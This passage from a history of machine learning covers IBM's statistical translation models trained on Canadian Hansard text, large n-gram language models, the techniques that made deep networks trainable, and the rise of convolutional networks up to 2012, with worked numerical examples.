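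Suppose there are only two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first each of the three French words has a probability of 1/3 as a translation of each English word. Every round then has two steps:

1. Each French word has one point, which the program divides among the English words in the paired sentence in proportion to the current probabilities. In the first round these are equal, so "la" gives half a point to "the" and half to "house" in the first pair, then half to "the" and half to "flower" in the second.
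2. For each English word, the program adds up the points and divides by the total. "The" has 1 point from "la" and 0.5 each from "maison" and "fleur", so its new probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. "House" has 0.5 from "la" and 0.5 from "maison", so both its probabilities are 0.5.

In the second round "maison" has a probability of 0.25 given "the" and 0.5 given "house", so two thirds of its point now goes to "house". The probabilities continue to separate:

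| Probability of | At the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "la" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| "maison" given "the" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| "la" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| "maison" given "house" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Because "the" appears with "la" twice, the program increasingly pairs those two words, which leaves "house" to pair with "maison". To translate "la maison", the program would score "the house" and "house the" as equally good matches for the French, because the translation model ignores word order. It would then use the language model to choose "the house".

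This is a simplified version of Model 1, the simplest of five. The full version adds an "empty" English word to account for French words with no English counterpart. The procedure is an example of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which was not available to Weaver because Leonard Baum proved its convergence only in 1972. The later models also account for where words tend to go, how many French words each English word produces ("not" usually produces two, "ne" and "pas") and the tendency of phrases to move as a unit. Each starts from estimates made with a simpler model.

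Handling each French word separately in step 1 is a mathematical shortcut. Two 30-word sentences can be matched up in about 5 × 10⁴⁴ ways if each French word can go with any English word or with none. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), their full account, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues showed that in Models 1 and 2 a program can sum over all these possibilities exactly without listing them. They hadn't known this in 1990, and they say this is why they had to limit themselves to 9,000 words in each language. In 1993 they used 42,005 English words and 58,016 French ones.

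### The Canadian parliament

Canadian law requires parliament to publish its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text, with the corresponding French, in computer-readable form. Its researchers compared sentence lengths to extract about three million pairs of sentences, roughly 99% of which were translations of each other.

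The 1990 pilot system learned from 117,000 of these pairs, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words. Of 73 new sentences, it translated 5% exactly as in Hansard and 48% reasonably. Correcting its output took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. In a separate experiment, the program assigned a probability of 0.992 to "bravo" as the French for "hear", because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

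Members of the group remembered the start of the project differently. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that he and Robert Mercer settled on translation during walks after lunch, and the group then looked for a suitable pair of texts. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, a 2013 talk by Mercer and Peter Brown, Brown says that their colleague John Cocke heard about Hansard from a stranger on a plane and kept urging them to use the French side, which they finally did while Jelinek was on holiday. When somebody asked why they had turned to translation, Mercer answered, "Probably because of the Hansards data." In both accounts, the group chose French because of the available text, and Brown thinks the results would have been much worse if that text had been in Japanese.

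Brown and colleagues blamed the long neglect of Weaver's idea on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text, and both were real obstacles. Training the 1993 models on 1,778,620 sentence pairs took just under 100 megabytes of memory, about 50 times the capacity of the CDC 6600, a 1960s supercomputer. But the IBM group had been using the same formula for speech since the 1970s and took up translation only after it found a suitable text. A small demonstration might have been possible earlier. One of the 1990 experiments used 40,000 sentence pairs, about 800,000 words in each language. IBM had once paid typists to copy a million words of children's books for its speech research, but nobody seems to have thought a translation experiment justified a similar effort.

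### Hostile reviews and slow acceptance

The group submitted its first results to COLING, a leading conference on computational linguistics, in 1988. An anonymous reviewer wrote that people had recognised Weaver's statistical approach as a mistake by 1950, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek printed part of the review in 2009, and Brown read it out in 2013. Jelinek calls this a rejection, but Brown says the conference accepted the paper anyway, and *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) appeared in its proceedings.

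The reviewer had the history partly wrong. Hutchins describes the response to Weaver as mixed, and says Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation took up Weaver's statistical approach to ambiguous words in 1950. But the review is good evidence that at least one expert rejected the method on principle, before seeing how well it translated. At project meetings organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work from the early 1990s, the IBM researchers discussed statistics while others discussed grammar and meaning. According to Brown, neither side had any idea what the other was talking about.

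There were also good reasons to doubt the method. IBM's computers took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. Wilks (1994), in *Stone Soup and the French Room*, judged that the method had done better than many sceptics expected, but that the purely statistical system had not matched SYSTRAN, a commercial translator with hand-written rules. Brown said the IBM group had never opposed linguistics but didn't know any. The group supplemented its statistics with a table of the forms of 12,000 French verbs, some simple grammar rules and entries from bilingual dictionaries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that statistics won by dispensing with human knowledge.

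In 2009, Jelinek called the statistical approach "clearly dominant" in both speech recognition and translation. If the 1988 paper counts as the first full statement of statistical translation, the method took at most 21 years to become dominant.

### More text or better methods

As the web grew, researchers could test whether more text helped more than better methods. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill chose the task of deciding which of several easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", belongs in a sentence. Any well-edited text provides training examples for this task because it already contains the right answers. Researchers were still comparing methods for most language tasks on a million words or less. Banko and Brill trained several methods on up to a billion words and found that accuracy kept improving and the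 ranking of the methods changed as the amount of text increased.

Banko and Brill suggested that collecting more text might do more for the field than refining methods on small collections. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested this by measuring how often individual words occur as a collection grows to a billion words. Many of the estimates stabilized, but for some words they did not. Free labels are also unusual. Translation systems need text that somebody has paid to have translated, except for the language model, which is trained on English alone.

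In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google took advantage of this in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. They trained language models on up to two trillion words, about 20,000 times the English half of IBM's Hansard collection, and the largest model stored about 300 billion word sequences. Even in a collection of this size, most possible sequences of five words never occur, so a model needs a rule, known as smoothing, for sequences it has not seen. Their rule was so crude that they named it Stupid Backoff. If a sequence occurs in the training text, its score is a simple proportion:

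score of "door" after "the red" = count of "the red door" / count of "the red"

If a word sequence never occurs in the training text, the program drops the earliest word and multiplies the score of the shorter sequence by 0.4. Suppose "the red door" never occurs, but "door" follows 2% of the occurrences of "red". The score for "the red door" is then 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008. These scores don't add up to 1, so they aren't proper probabilities.

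The best rule available, Kneser-Ney smoothing, lowers the counts of observed sequences and redistributes the probability this frees. It also considers how many different words a word follows. "Francisco" is common but nearly always comes after "San", so it is an unlikely word after "red". Kneser-Ney gave better translations with little training text, but the cruder Stupid Backoff came close to it as the amount increased. Brants and colleagues never compared the two on the full two trillion words, because they estimated that training a Kneser-Ney model on the web text would take about a week on 1,500 machines and considered that too much computation. Stupid Backoff's advantage was partly that they could use it on more text.

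Brown and Mercer had expected the field to move towards decision trees, which ask selected questions about the earlier words in a sentence. When Brown learned in 2013 that Google simply used sequences of five words, he joked that this really was the crude force of computers. Jelinek explains that decision trees improved language models, but not enough to justify the added complexity once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. At the same event, the linguist Philip Resnik said it was depressing to work on an idea for a year and then find that doubling the language model's training text helped more.

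Google and others began replacing statistical translation with neural networks around 2016. These networks estimate P(e given f) directly, an option that Brown and colleagues considered in 1993 and rejected. Their word-based models gave most of their probability to badly formed sentences, so they needed a separate language model to produce well-formed English. A neural network could learn to translate and to produce well-formed English together, from the same kind of paired text.

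## Deep networks trained by backpropagation, 1987 to 2012

For about 20 years after 1986, most researchers used backpropagation only on networks with a single hidden layer, because deeper networks were hard to train and seldom did better. Convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, were the main exception. In the late 1990s, when most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in backpropagation, psychologists still used it to model the mind and companies used it to detect credit-card fraud.

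In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded that the feedforward networks of the day (networks without loops) were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception, whatever hardware they ran on. They thought that the hard part was finding the right way to represent a problem and that learning was secondary.

### Support vector machines

The method that replaced networks for many researchers was the support vector machine, a kernel machine that Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Labs. It learns one layer of weights over fixed comparisons between examples. To classify a new example x, it compares x with the training examples x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

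score = w₁ × K(x, x₁) + w₂ × K(x, x₂) + … + b

The kernel, K, is a formula the researcher picks in advance. A common choice is e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the two examples. Identical examples have a similarity of 1, and examples at distances of 1 and 2 have similarities of 0.37 and 0.02. Suppose the machine uses only two training images, a 3 with weight +1 and an 8 with weight −1, and b is zero. A new image at distance 1 from the 3 and distance 2 from the 8 scores 0.37 − 0.02 = 0.35, which is positive, so the machine classifies it as a 3. Training sets the weights to make the gap between the two classes as wide as possible.

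Researchers had good reasons to like support vector machines. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, a summary by LeCun, Bengio, Vapnik and colleagues, explains that a support vector machine minimises a quadratic function with linear constraints, whereas a network's error function is not convex. The quadratic function is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for training to get stuck in, so two people with the same data and settings get the same result. A network's result also depends on the random starting weights, the step size and when training stops. Support vector machines therefore needed less expertise, and a theory related the width of the gap to the error on new examples.

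Support vector machines were also slightly more accurate. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) list the best results on the MNIST digits for methods that use no information about the layout of the pixels. A support vector machine had an error rate of 1.4%. One network trained by backpropagation had an error rate of 2.95%, and others reached about 1.5%, either with small initial weights, a different measure of error and very gentle learning, or with a carefully chosen penalty on large weights.

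Nobody could explain why networks worked as well as they did. The statistician Leo Breiman refereed papers for NIPS, the main neural-network conference, and his *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (1995) lists questions he considered largely unanswered. He asked why networks with very many weights don't overfit (memorise their training examples), and why backpropagation doesn't end up in a poor local minimum. In asking both questions, he took for granted that large networks did better than statisticians expected. Breiman wanted fewer theorems and more experiments, but for anyone who wanted a method with guarantees, the lack of an explanation was a reason to prefer support vector machines. Vapnik and his colleague Larry Jackel made a bet that year about whether anyone would find an explanation.

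### Vanishing gradients

Networks with many layers had a more specific problem. At every layer, the backward pass multiplies by the slope of the unit's curve. The logistic curve is steepest when the output is 0.5, and even there its slope is only 0.25. Over several layers these factors multiply:

| Layers crossed | Every output is 0.5 | Every output is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.000006 |
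| 10 | 0.000001 | 0.00000000003 |

Even in the best case, the slopes of ten layers shrink the signal about a million-fold. The last layers learn at a normal speed, while the first ones stay close to their random starting values. A faster computer helps little, because the early weights would need about a million times as many steps to move as far as the weights in the last layers.

The backward pass also multiplies by the weights, so a larger weight can offset a small slope, as a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 0.25. But large weights produce large sums, which push the units onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. If the units stay near the middle and the weights are above 4, the signal grows from layer to layer and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed this problem in 1991.

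### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton and colleagues got around the problem by training each layer separately, without sending any signal through the others. They used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a version of Hinton's earlier Boltzmann machine that has no connections between units in the same layer. Training on images works like this:

1. Each hidden unit switches on with a probability that depends on the pixels of a training image.
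2. The program uses the hidden units and the same weights to reconstruct the image, and then works out the hidden units again from the reconstruction.
3. Each weight rises in proportion to how often its pixel and hidden unit are on together for real images, minus how often they are on together for reconstructions.
4. When the layer has learned to reconstruct the images well, the program freezes its weights and uses its hidden units as the data for the next layer.

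The original Boltzmann machine had to settle into a steady state for every measurement. This procedure used a single pass back and forth between layers instead, which was a crude substitute but worked. It also needed no labels until the top layer.

Hinton and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights on MNIST. Each layer took a few hours to train on a 3 GHz processor, after which the network's error was 2.49%. A much slower stage of fine-tuning, which did not use backpropagation, cut the error to 1.25% and brought the total training time to about a week. The network made 15 fewer mistakes in 10,000 than the support vector machine, a gap small enough to be luck. Partly because fine-tuning was too slow, they hadn't tried adding distorted copies of the training images, which had helped other methods.

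Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) got a stronger result the same year, and they did fine-tune with backpropagation. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. Theirs reduced 784 pixels to six numbers through layers of 400, 200, 100, 50 and 25 units, then rebuilt the image through the same layers in reverse order. The images showed curves that six numbers fully determined, so a perfect solution existed. After layer-by-layer training, the network rebuilt the curves almost perfectly. Without it, the network produced the average of the training images for every input, however long backpropagation continued.

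Layer-by-layer training turned out to be only one way to get a deep network started, though many researchers had taken this result as proof that it was necessary. In 2010 Martens trained the same autoencoders without it and got better results (*Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*). His method measures how the gradient changes as the weights change, as well as the gradient itself, so it can take long steps in directions where the slope is small but steady. Sutskever (2013) notes that the method works from certain kinds of random starting weights.

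In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, Schmidhuber (2015) also objects to dating the revival of deep networks to 2006. He had used unsupervised training in a similar way on recurrent networks in the early 1990s, and says his group had largely replaced it with ordinary training with labels by the end of that decade. He adds that very deep networks were not commercially viable until computers got faster.

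### Better starting weights and rectified units

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, investigated what went wrong when people trained deep networks with backpropagation alone. They used networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units. One task was to name the triangles, parallelograms and ellipses in small computer-generated pictures. The researchers could generate as many pictures as they wanted, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

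With logistic units, the outputs of the last hidden layer soon fell to nearly 0, where the curve is flat and blocks the gradient. Glorot and Bengio suggest that this happens because the first layers start out random, so their signals are of no use to the output layer. The quickest way to reduce the error is to suppress those signals, which pushes the outputs of the last hidden layer towards 0. A network with four hidden layers eventually recovered, but one with five never did. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, but it is steepest at 0, so pushing outputs towards 0 does not block the gradient.

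The usual starting weights were also too small. For a layer with n inputs, researchers typically picked them at random between −1/√n and 1/√n. Each weight then has variance 1/(3n), and each unit adds up n weighted inputs, so the signal's variance falls to n × 1/(3n) = 1/3 of its previous value at every layer. After ten layers the signal is typically 243 times smaller. Logistic units would shrink it another million-fold, making it about 250 million times smaller in total.

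Glorot and Bengio proposed picking the weights between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m), where m is the number of units in the next layer. If the layers are the same size, this keeps the variance constant and makes every starting weight only 1.73 times as large as before. With 1,000 units per layer, the limit rises from 0.032 to 0.055.

The table gives the test errors of their networks with five hidden layers.

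| Units and starting weights | Generated shapes | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, usual weights | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% |
| Tanh, usual weights | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh, new weights | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% |

The shapes task has nine possible answers, so random guessing is wrong 89% of the time, and the logistic network had barely learned anything. The improvements on digits and photographs were much smaller. Vanishing signals are also an incomplete explanation. Glorot and Bengio were surprised to find that the weight gradients began at about the same size in every layer. Their explanation is that these gradients also depend on the units' inputs, which are weakest in the last layers, where the backward signal is strongest, so the two effects cancel. All the gradients still shrink together as the network gets deeper.

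The other fix was to replace the curve with a rectified linear unit, which sets negative sums to 0. The slope is 1 for positive sums, so the slopes along a route through active units multiply to 1, however many layers there are. For negative sums the slope is 0, as it was for Rosenblatt's threshold units, and no error signal gets through. But about half the units are active at the start, so many routes remain open. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) tested whether the zero slope hurt training by comparing the unit with a smooth version that has no flat part. Without layer-by-layer training, the smooth version did worse on all four of their image datasets.

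Rectified units also removed most of the benefit of layer-by-layer training. On photographs of toys, layer-by-layer training reduced the error of tanh networks from 19.3% to 17.7%, but the rectified network had an error of 16.4% without it and 16.5% with it. The method still helped when labels were scarce. Glorot and colleagues trained networks to predict star ratings from restaurant reviews, using 10,000 reviews with ratings and 300,000 without. The typical error was 0.75 stars with layer-by-layer training and at least 0.83 without it.

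None of this required new mathematics. In the 1990s, some researchers were already using tanh units, and others had put rectified units in recurrent networks.

### A plain network on a graphics card

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues came close to a controlled test of the hardware explanation in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010). The best methods on MNIST had become complicated by then, and the record, an error of 0.39%, belonged to a convolutional network with layer-by-layer training. Cireşan and colleagues asked whether plain networks were unsuited to the task or just needed more training than anyone had given them.

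They used ordinary backpropagation, updating the weights after every image, with a step size that shrank over time. Before each sweep through the 60,000 training images, the program slightly rotated, stretched and slanted every image and added wavy distortions that imitate an unsteady hand. It rotated most digits by up to 15 degrees, but 1s and 7s by only half as much, because those two digits look alike. A GPU ran the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the computer's main processor. The last column below uses that factor to estimate how long the main processor would have needed alone.

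| Units in each hidden layer | Weights (millions) | Test error | Hours with GPU | Days without GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000, 500 | 1.34 | 0.49% | 23 | 39 |
| 1500, 1000, 500 | 3.26 | 0.46% | 44 | 74 |
| 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 6.69 | 0.41% | 67 | 111 |
| 2500, 2000, 1500, 1000, 500 | 12.11 | 0.35% | 115 | 191 |
| nine layers of 1000 | 8.86 | 0.44% | 108 | 180 |

The new record beat the old one by only four images in 10,000, which is weak evidence about which method is more accurate. Still, a plain network had matched the elaborate ones, which was surprising. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress may matter more than algorithmic progress. Schmidhuber, a co-author, repeated this in his critique.

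The experiment changed network size and the amount of data at the same time, but a follow-up separates their effects. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) trained small networks with one hidden layer of 800 units. Their error rate was about 1.8% with the original training images and about 0.7% with distorted ones. Distortion removed roughly 1.1 percentage points, and the larger, deeper network removed another 0.35. In 2003, researchers had already reached 0.70% with a network of the same size and no GPU. So most of the improvement came from extra data that people could have used earlier, and only the remainder needed the new hardware.

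The networks were also more modern than the description suggests. They had tanh units, scaled to have a slope of 1.14 at 0, and starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. With these settings, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units multiplies the signal's variance by 1,000 × 0.05²/3 × 1.14², or about 1.09, which is close to the factor of 1 that Glorot and Bengio recommended. The nine-layer network could learn partly because its starting weights happened to be the right size.

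### Speech recognition

Deep networks had their first major practical success in speech recognition. Speech recognisers of the time cut a recording into short frames and estimated how well each possible speech sound fitted each frame. The standard method used Gaussian mixtures, which describe each sound as a combination of bell curves. Some groups had tried networks with one hidden layer around 1990. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint overview by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) recall that these networks did not improve results enough to displace Gaussian mixtures, and that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms could then handle many layers and a lot of data.

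The first good results with deep networks, from 2009 on, were on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. Three of the groups then moved on to five tasks with large vocabularies. The most striking improvement was on telephone conversations, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the share of wrong words from 27.4% to 18.5%. A second paper, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, breaks the improvement down:

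| System | Hours of training speech | Weights (millions) | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 29.4 | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer | 309 | 45.1 | 25.7% |
| Network, seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 | 19.6% |
| The same network, after refinements | 309 | 15.2 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker | over 2,000 | 102.4 | 18.6% |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence from this period that depth helps, because the two networks have the same number of weights and were trained on the same data. Making the single hidden layer several times wider hardly helped. The deep network also matched the best conventional system, which was trained on about seven times as much speech.

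Most of this did not come from layer-by-layer pre-training without labels. Seide and colleagues found that such pre-training helped most in networks with two hidden layers and helped less as they added more. They got slightly better results from a simpler procedure that also adds one layer at a time but uses labels throughout. Dahl et al. (2011), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR*, likewise say that researchers often found pre-training helpful but could train some deep networks without it.

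Researchers had also held the field back by long assuming, wrongly, that a network could not directly predict the thousands of variants that speech sounds take depending on the neighbouring sounds. Earlier systems had split the job into parts. Seide and colleagues' recogniser predicted 9,304 variants directly, which they call a critical factor in their results.

Deep networks also learned some adjustments that engineers had built in by hand. One standard technique stretches or compresses the frequencies of a recording to allow for the size of the speaker's vocal tract. It reduced errors by 9% with Gaussian mixtures and 7% with a shallow network, but only 2% with a deep one, which had mostly learned to make the adjustment itself. This result counts against Geman and colleagues' view that representation was the real challenge and learning was secondary.

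### Hinton's diagnosis

Hinton later said that backpropagation disappointed people in the 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights were badly chosen, usually too small. He rejects the popular explanation that backpropagation can't make good use of several hidden layers. Hinton and Salakhutdinov had named the same three factors in 2006, writing, "All three conditions are now satisfied."

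The figure for computers is about right. Cireşan and colleagues estimate that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tested networks on MNIST in the 1990s. Their GPU sped up training by another factor of 40, so without both gains training would have been at least 800 times slower, and their best network would have taken more than ten years. Training on speech would have taken even longer. At the usual 100 frames a second, 309 hours of speech is 111 million frames. One sweep through them with 45 million weights takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, and training needs several sweeps. A workstation of the early 1990s doing 100 million operations a second would have needed nearly ten years for each sweep.

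However, less ambitious networks might have been possible in the 1990s. Cireşan and colleagues report that even their large networks got below 1% error in under two hours. That training would have taken about two months on a 1990s processor, which is slow but not absurd, and the result would have beaten the plain support vector machine. But training on altered images also improves support vector machines, and one reached 0.56% error in 2002 using copies shifted by a pixel or two.

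The evidence on data is more mixed. Glorot and Bengio's five-layer tanh network had an error of 50.5% on the shapes task after training on 100,000 pictures, and 15.6% after training on about 50 million. This fits Hinton's "hundreds of times" well. So does the MNIST record, since Cireşan and colleagues' count of weight updates implies that their largest network saw at least 80 million distorted images, over a thousand for each original. But computers generated those images, and nobody had to label them. In speech, the 309 hours came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls recorded in the early 1990s. Labelled speech on this scale had existed for most of the period of neglect, but researchers lacked a way to train a deep network on it.

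Whether the old method needed a fix depends on the version. A deep network of logistic units with the usual starting weights, the natural extension of the 1986 experiments, failed in 2010 on a modern computer with unlimited data. For this version, Geman and colleagues were right that better hardware would not make the networks of their day work. A deep network of tanh units with slightly larger starting weights worked with plain backpropagation once it had enough computing power. These changes were tiny, and a researcher could have derived them with pencil and paper in 1990.

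Finding them by experiment would have been much harder. One of Glorot and Bengio's five-layer runs took about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, which would have taken nearly six months on the same early-1990s workstation. They needed dozens of runs to compare units, starting weights and step sizes. A researcher in 1990 whose deep network failed could not easily have told whether it needed better weights, more data or another year of training.

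## Convolutional networks and ImageNet, 1980 to 2012

Convolutional networks were the only deep networks that researchers could train well in 1989. Banks used them to read cheques in the 1990s. But most computer-vision researchers relied on hand-designed features for photographs until 2012, when a convolutional network won the ImageNet contest by almost 11 percentage points.

### How a convolutional network works

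A convolutional layer applies one small grid of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image, whereas every unit in an ordinary layer has its own weight for every pixel.

Take an image with three rows of four pixels, each row reading 0, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. The filter has two rows, each with the weights −1 and 1. At every position, the program multiplies the four weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products:

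| Filter position | Pixels underneath, in each row | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Right | 1, 1 | 0 |

The output is large only where dark pixels meet bright ones. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, the outputs become 2, 0, 0, so the same four weights detect the edge wherever it is. An ordinary layer has to learn a separate detector for each position, so it needs training images with edges in every position. In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton says this is why sharing weights makes a network much more data-efficient.

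A layer has several filters, all trained by backpropagation. The gradient for each shared weight is the sum of the gradients from every position where the weight was used. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they can combine edges into corners and corners into larger shapes. Many networks also pool outputs between these layers, replacing each small block with its largest value or its average. In the example, the largest output is 2 wherever the edge is, so a small shift of the image makes no difference to the next layer.

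The saving in weights is large even for tiny images. Yann LeCun's 1989 network took in images of 16 × 16 pixels, and its first layer applied 12 filters of 5 × 5 weights at 64 positions each, giving 768 units. Leaving out each unit's adjustable threshold, the layer could have been designed in three ways:

| Design of the first layer | Weights |
|---|---|
| Each unit sees the whole image | 196,608 |
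| Each unit sees one 5 × 5 patch and has its own weights | 19,200 |
| Units with the same filter share its weights | 300 |

Convolution also saves computation when a program searches a large picture for an object. In *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, LeCun (2013) gives figures for a detector that examines 96 × 96 pixel windows, spaced 12 pixels apart, in a 480 × 480 picture. Running the detector separately on each window takes 5.1 billion multiplications, while a convolutional network needs only 232 million because overlapping windows share most of their calculations.

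### From the Neocognitron to cheque readers

The design of convolutional networks came from neuroscience. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described simple cells in the visual cortex, which detect a feature such as an edge in one place, and complex cells, which combine the signals of nearby simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in his 1980 Neocognitron, which could recognise handwritten characters, according to course notes from UOIT, a Canadian university. But Fukushima did not have backpropagation, so he could not train all the layers together to give the right answers. The Neocognitron was therefore a forerunner of the method that became dominant, and LeCun's 1989 network was the first full version.

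LeCun described how he developed his convolutional network in an interview with Tom Mitchell for the podcast *Machine Learning*. The network he built for his doctorate in France had local connections but no shared weights. To add them he needed better software, which he and a student, Léon Bottou, wrote from scratch. He finished the software as a postdoctoral researcher in Toronto, where Hinton thought he was doing nothing because he spent all his time programming. By early 1988 he had good results on characters he had drawn with a mouse.

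Bell Labs hired him that October and gave him a powerful computer and about 7,000 handwritten postcode digits, a collection he considered huge. Within two months he had beaten every earlier result on them. The published network had 9,760 weights, took three days to train on a Sun workstation and misread 5.0% of the test digits. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of lessons based on this work, calls it possibly the earliest real-world application of a network trained entirely by backpropagation.

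Reading the amount on a cheque is harder than reading a single digit, because nobody has marked where one digit ends and the next begins. LeCun, Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner had their program consider many ways to cut up the handwriting. The network scored the pieces, and the program picked the sequence with the best total. They trained the whole system on complete amounts, without marking where the digits were. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* cites the journalist Cade Metz as saying that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

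The project ended in 1996 because AT&T split itself up, not because of poor results. LeCun stayed with one company, while the engineers who turned his research into products went to another. The patents on convolutional networks went to a third, NCR, where, he says, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun then worked on image compression for about five years. The group published the full account of its methods only in 1998, when neural networks were already out of favour.

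Companies continued to use convolutional networks. LeCun lists handwriting recognition at Microsoft in the early 2000s and face detection at NEC in 2005. So they were neglected for photographs of everyday objects when they were already well established for handwriting.

### Hand-designed features

From about 2005, the standard way to recognise objects in photographs had four steps:

1. Cut the picture into small overlapping patches and measure how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. SIFT and HOG were the two best-known recipes for this.
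2. Sort the patches into types, with similar patches in the same type.
3. Count how often each type occurs in each region of the picture.
4. Train a support vector machine to recognise objects from these counts.

Only the last step used labels. LeCun pointed out that the procedure was "not very different from ConvNets", since both apply filters, transform the results and pool them over regions. The main difference was that experts had designed the filters, whereas a convolutional network learned them. He added that designing features was "the bread-and-butter" of many vision researchers, which created some resistance to learning them.

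Those researchers also had evidence on their side. A popular benchmark of the time, Caltech-101, had about 9,000 photographs in 101 categories, or roughly 90 per category. Slides for a panel by LeCun, Ponce and Hebert give these results:

| System | Correct on Caltech-101 |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network, trained with labels only | 20% |
| Convolutional network, with unsupervised training | 54% |
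| Hand-designed filters | 59% |
| One layer of learned filters, S-shaped units | 16% |
| The same layer, using absolute values instead | 51% |
| The same layer, with contrast normalisation as well | 58% |

Anyone choosing between the first and third systems would reasonably have picked the hand-designed filters. But the last three rows suggest that a shortage of labelled pictures was only part of the problem. Replacing the S-shaped function with the absolute value, a one-line change to the program, more than tripled the accuracy of a single learned layer. Adding contrast normalisation, which evens out differences in brightness and contrast between neighbouring regions, brought it close to the hand-designed system. The 20% network also used S-shaped units, which may account for some of its low accuracy.

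### The rejected paper of 2012

Several prominent neural-network researchers recall having work rejected because of its subject. LeCun says that NIPS refused a workshop on deep learning in 2007, so he and his colleagues held an unofficial one that drew hundreds of people. Hinton says that NIPS rejected one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning, and that a reviewer told Bengio around 2009 that neural-network papers had no place at a machine-learning conference.

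The best-documented case is a paper that LeCun's group submitted to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference. In *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, Farabet, Couprie and colleagues (2012) set out to label every pixel in a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. They ran the same convolutional network on three versions of each picture, at full, half and quarter size, so that each pixel's label could depend on both fine detail and the wider scene. They then divided the picture into regions and gave each region a single label.

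All three reviews were very negative. LeCun told Mitchell that the reviewers asked why anyone would learn features instead of building them in, and didn't believe that a method they had never heard of could work so well. Hinton remembers one reviewer objecting that the paper said nothing about computer vision because everything in it was learned.

LeCun wrote to Serge Belongie, one of the conference's program chairs. LeCun had held the same job and knew that Belongie could not change the decision. By his account, he wrote that machine-learning researchers had no reason to submit papers to CVPR, because nobody there could understand them, and that he would tell his students not to bother any more. ICML, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper that year.

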